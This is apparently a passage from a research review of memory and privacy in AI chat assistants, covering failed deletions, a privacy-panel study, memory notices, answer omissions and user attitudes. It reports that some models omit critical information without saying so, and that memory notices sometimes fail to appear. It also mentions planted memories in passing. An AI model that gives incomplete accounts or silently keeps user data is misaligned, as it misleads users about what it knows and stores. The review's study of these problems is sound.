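Seeing a deletion fail might make people share less or stop using the assistant, or it might change nothing. Nobody seems to have measured the effect. Participants in the survey by Kwesi and colleagues expressed doubts about privacy controls, but they were considering imagined chatbots, not a deletion they had seen fail. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give people an invented persona, have them delete a detail, and randomly show half of them an answer in which the detail returns. They would then count how many people in each group disclose the next sensitive detail a task invites. Detecting a fall in disclosure from 60% to 45% would take about 170 people in each group.

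Notices might correct wrong beliefs before they cause harm. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, built a copy of ChatGPT's interface with a privacy panel. The panel appeared when a user tried to send a message containing details such as names, addresses or phone numbers. It offered to mask them, linked to the switches for memory and training, and answered common questions. Ten computer science students did one session of tasks without the panel and another with it.

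At least a week later, two of the ten students named turning off memory as a way to protect information, up from none before the study. The number who named opting out of training fell from two to one. Masking changed much more, with all ten students mentioning replacing or removing individual details, up from three. The students seem to have learned from the panel to be careful about what they type, but they seem to have learned rather little about what happens to it later.

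Even the small gain on memory is hard to interpret. There was no control group, and answering the first questionnaire may itself have prompted some students to think about the subject. The students listed protections they knew of, which doesn't show whether they understood them. In the simulation, "memory" meant the chatbot could see the last seven messages instead of one. A student could have learned where the switch was and still not known that ChatGPT carries information between conversations.

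ChatGPT sometimes tells users when it updates its memory, but Zaman and Hoque found in their own trials that the notice didn't always appear. An unreliable notice could do more harm than none, because users who have seen it once may take its absence to mean that ChatGPT saved nothing. No study seems to have tested whether the list of sources under some ChatGPT replies changes what users believe about memory. When people use Copilot at work, Microsoft records changes to its memory in an audit log that the organization's security staff can search. The log helps staff investigate a planted memory but doesn't inform the person using Copilot.

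A model can also tell users that its answer is incomplete and still leave out critical information. Cahyono instructed models to keep critical information and to say when they had left details out. With this instruction, only 2% to 8% of answers had a gap that the model didn't mention. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still omitted something critical in 58% of its answers, compared with 68% without the instruction. Four of the five models restored more of the content when they listed the essential points before seeing the user's profile.

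### What users gain from memory

Memory also prevents harm. The assistant that recalled 97% of the facts mentioned in passing could steer a user away from penicillin without a reminder, while one with memory turned off could not. Stored information can also improve answers. When invented users had expressed a correct view earlier, the memory systems tested by Bensal and colleagues corrected 72% to 87% of a model's wrong answers on moral questions and 38% to 43% on science questions. For science questions, letting the model read the old chat worked about as well, so the gain there came from having the information, not from how the software stored it.

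Many people presumably accept the loss of privacy in return, and there is some evidence that they are relaxed about it. In the two-week study by Jain and colleagues, participants knew that researchers were collecting their chats and could withdraw any exchange they liked. Only six people did, withdrawing 14 queries in total, although the average participant sent 90. However, the participants were paid volunteers and may have kept their most private questions for another chatbot.

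It is harder to show whether people accept the trade knowingly. No survey seems to have shown users everything an assistant had stored before asking them. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed didn't know they could manage memories. Others wanted memory to work differently, for example with separate identities for separate parts of their lives, or with entries they wrote themselves and the model didn't reword. One user of an AI companion in *Before Bringing It Up* would rather the AI had not kept a passing mood, but said "one week is enough" if it had to.
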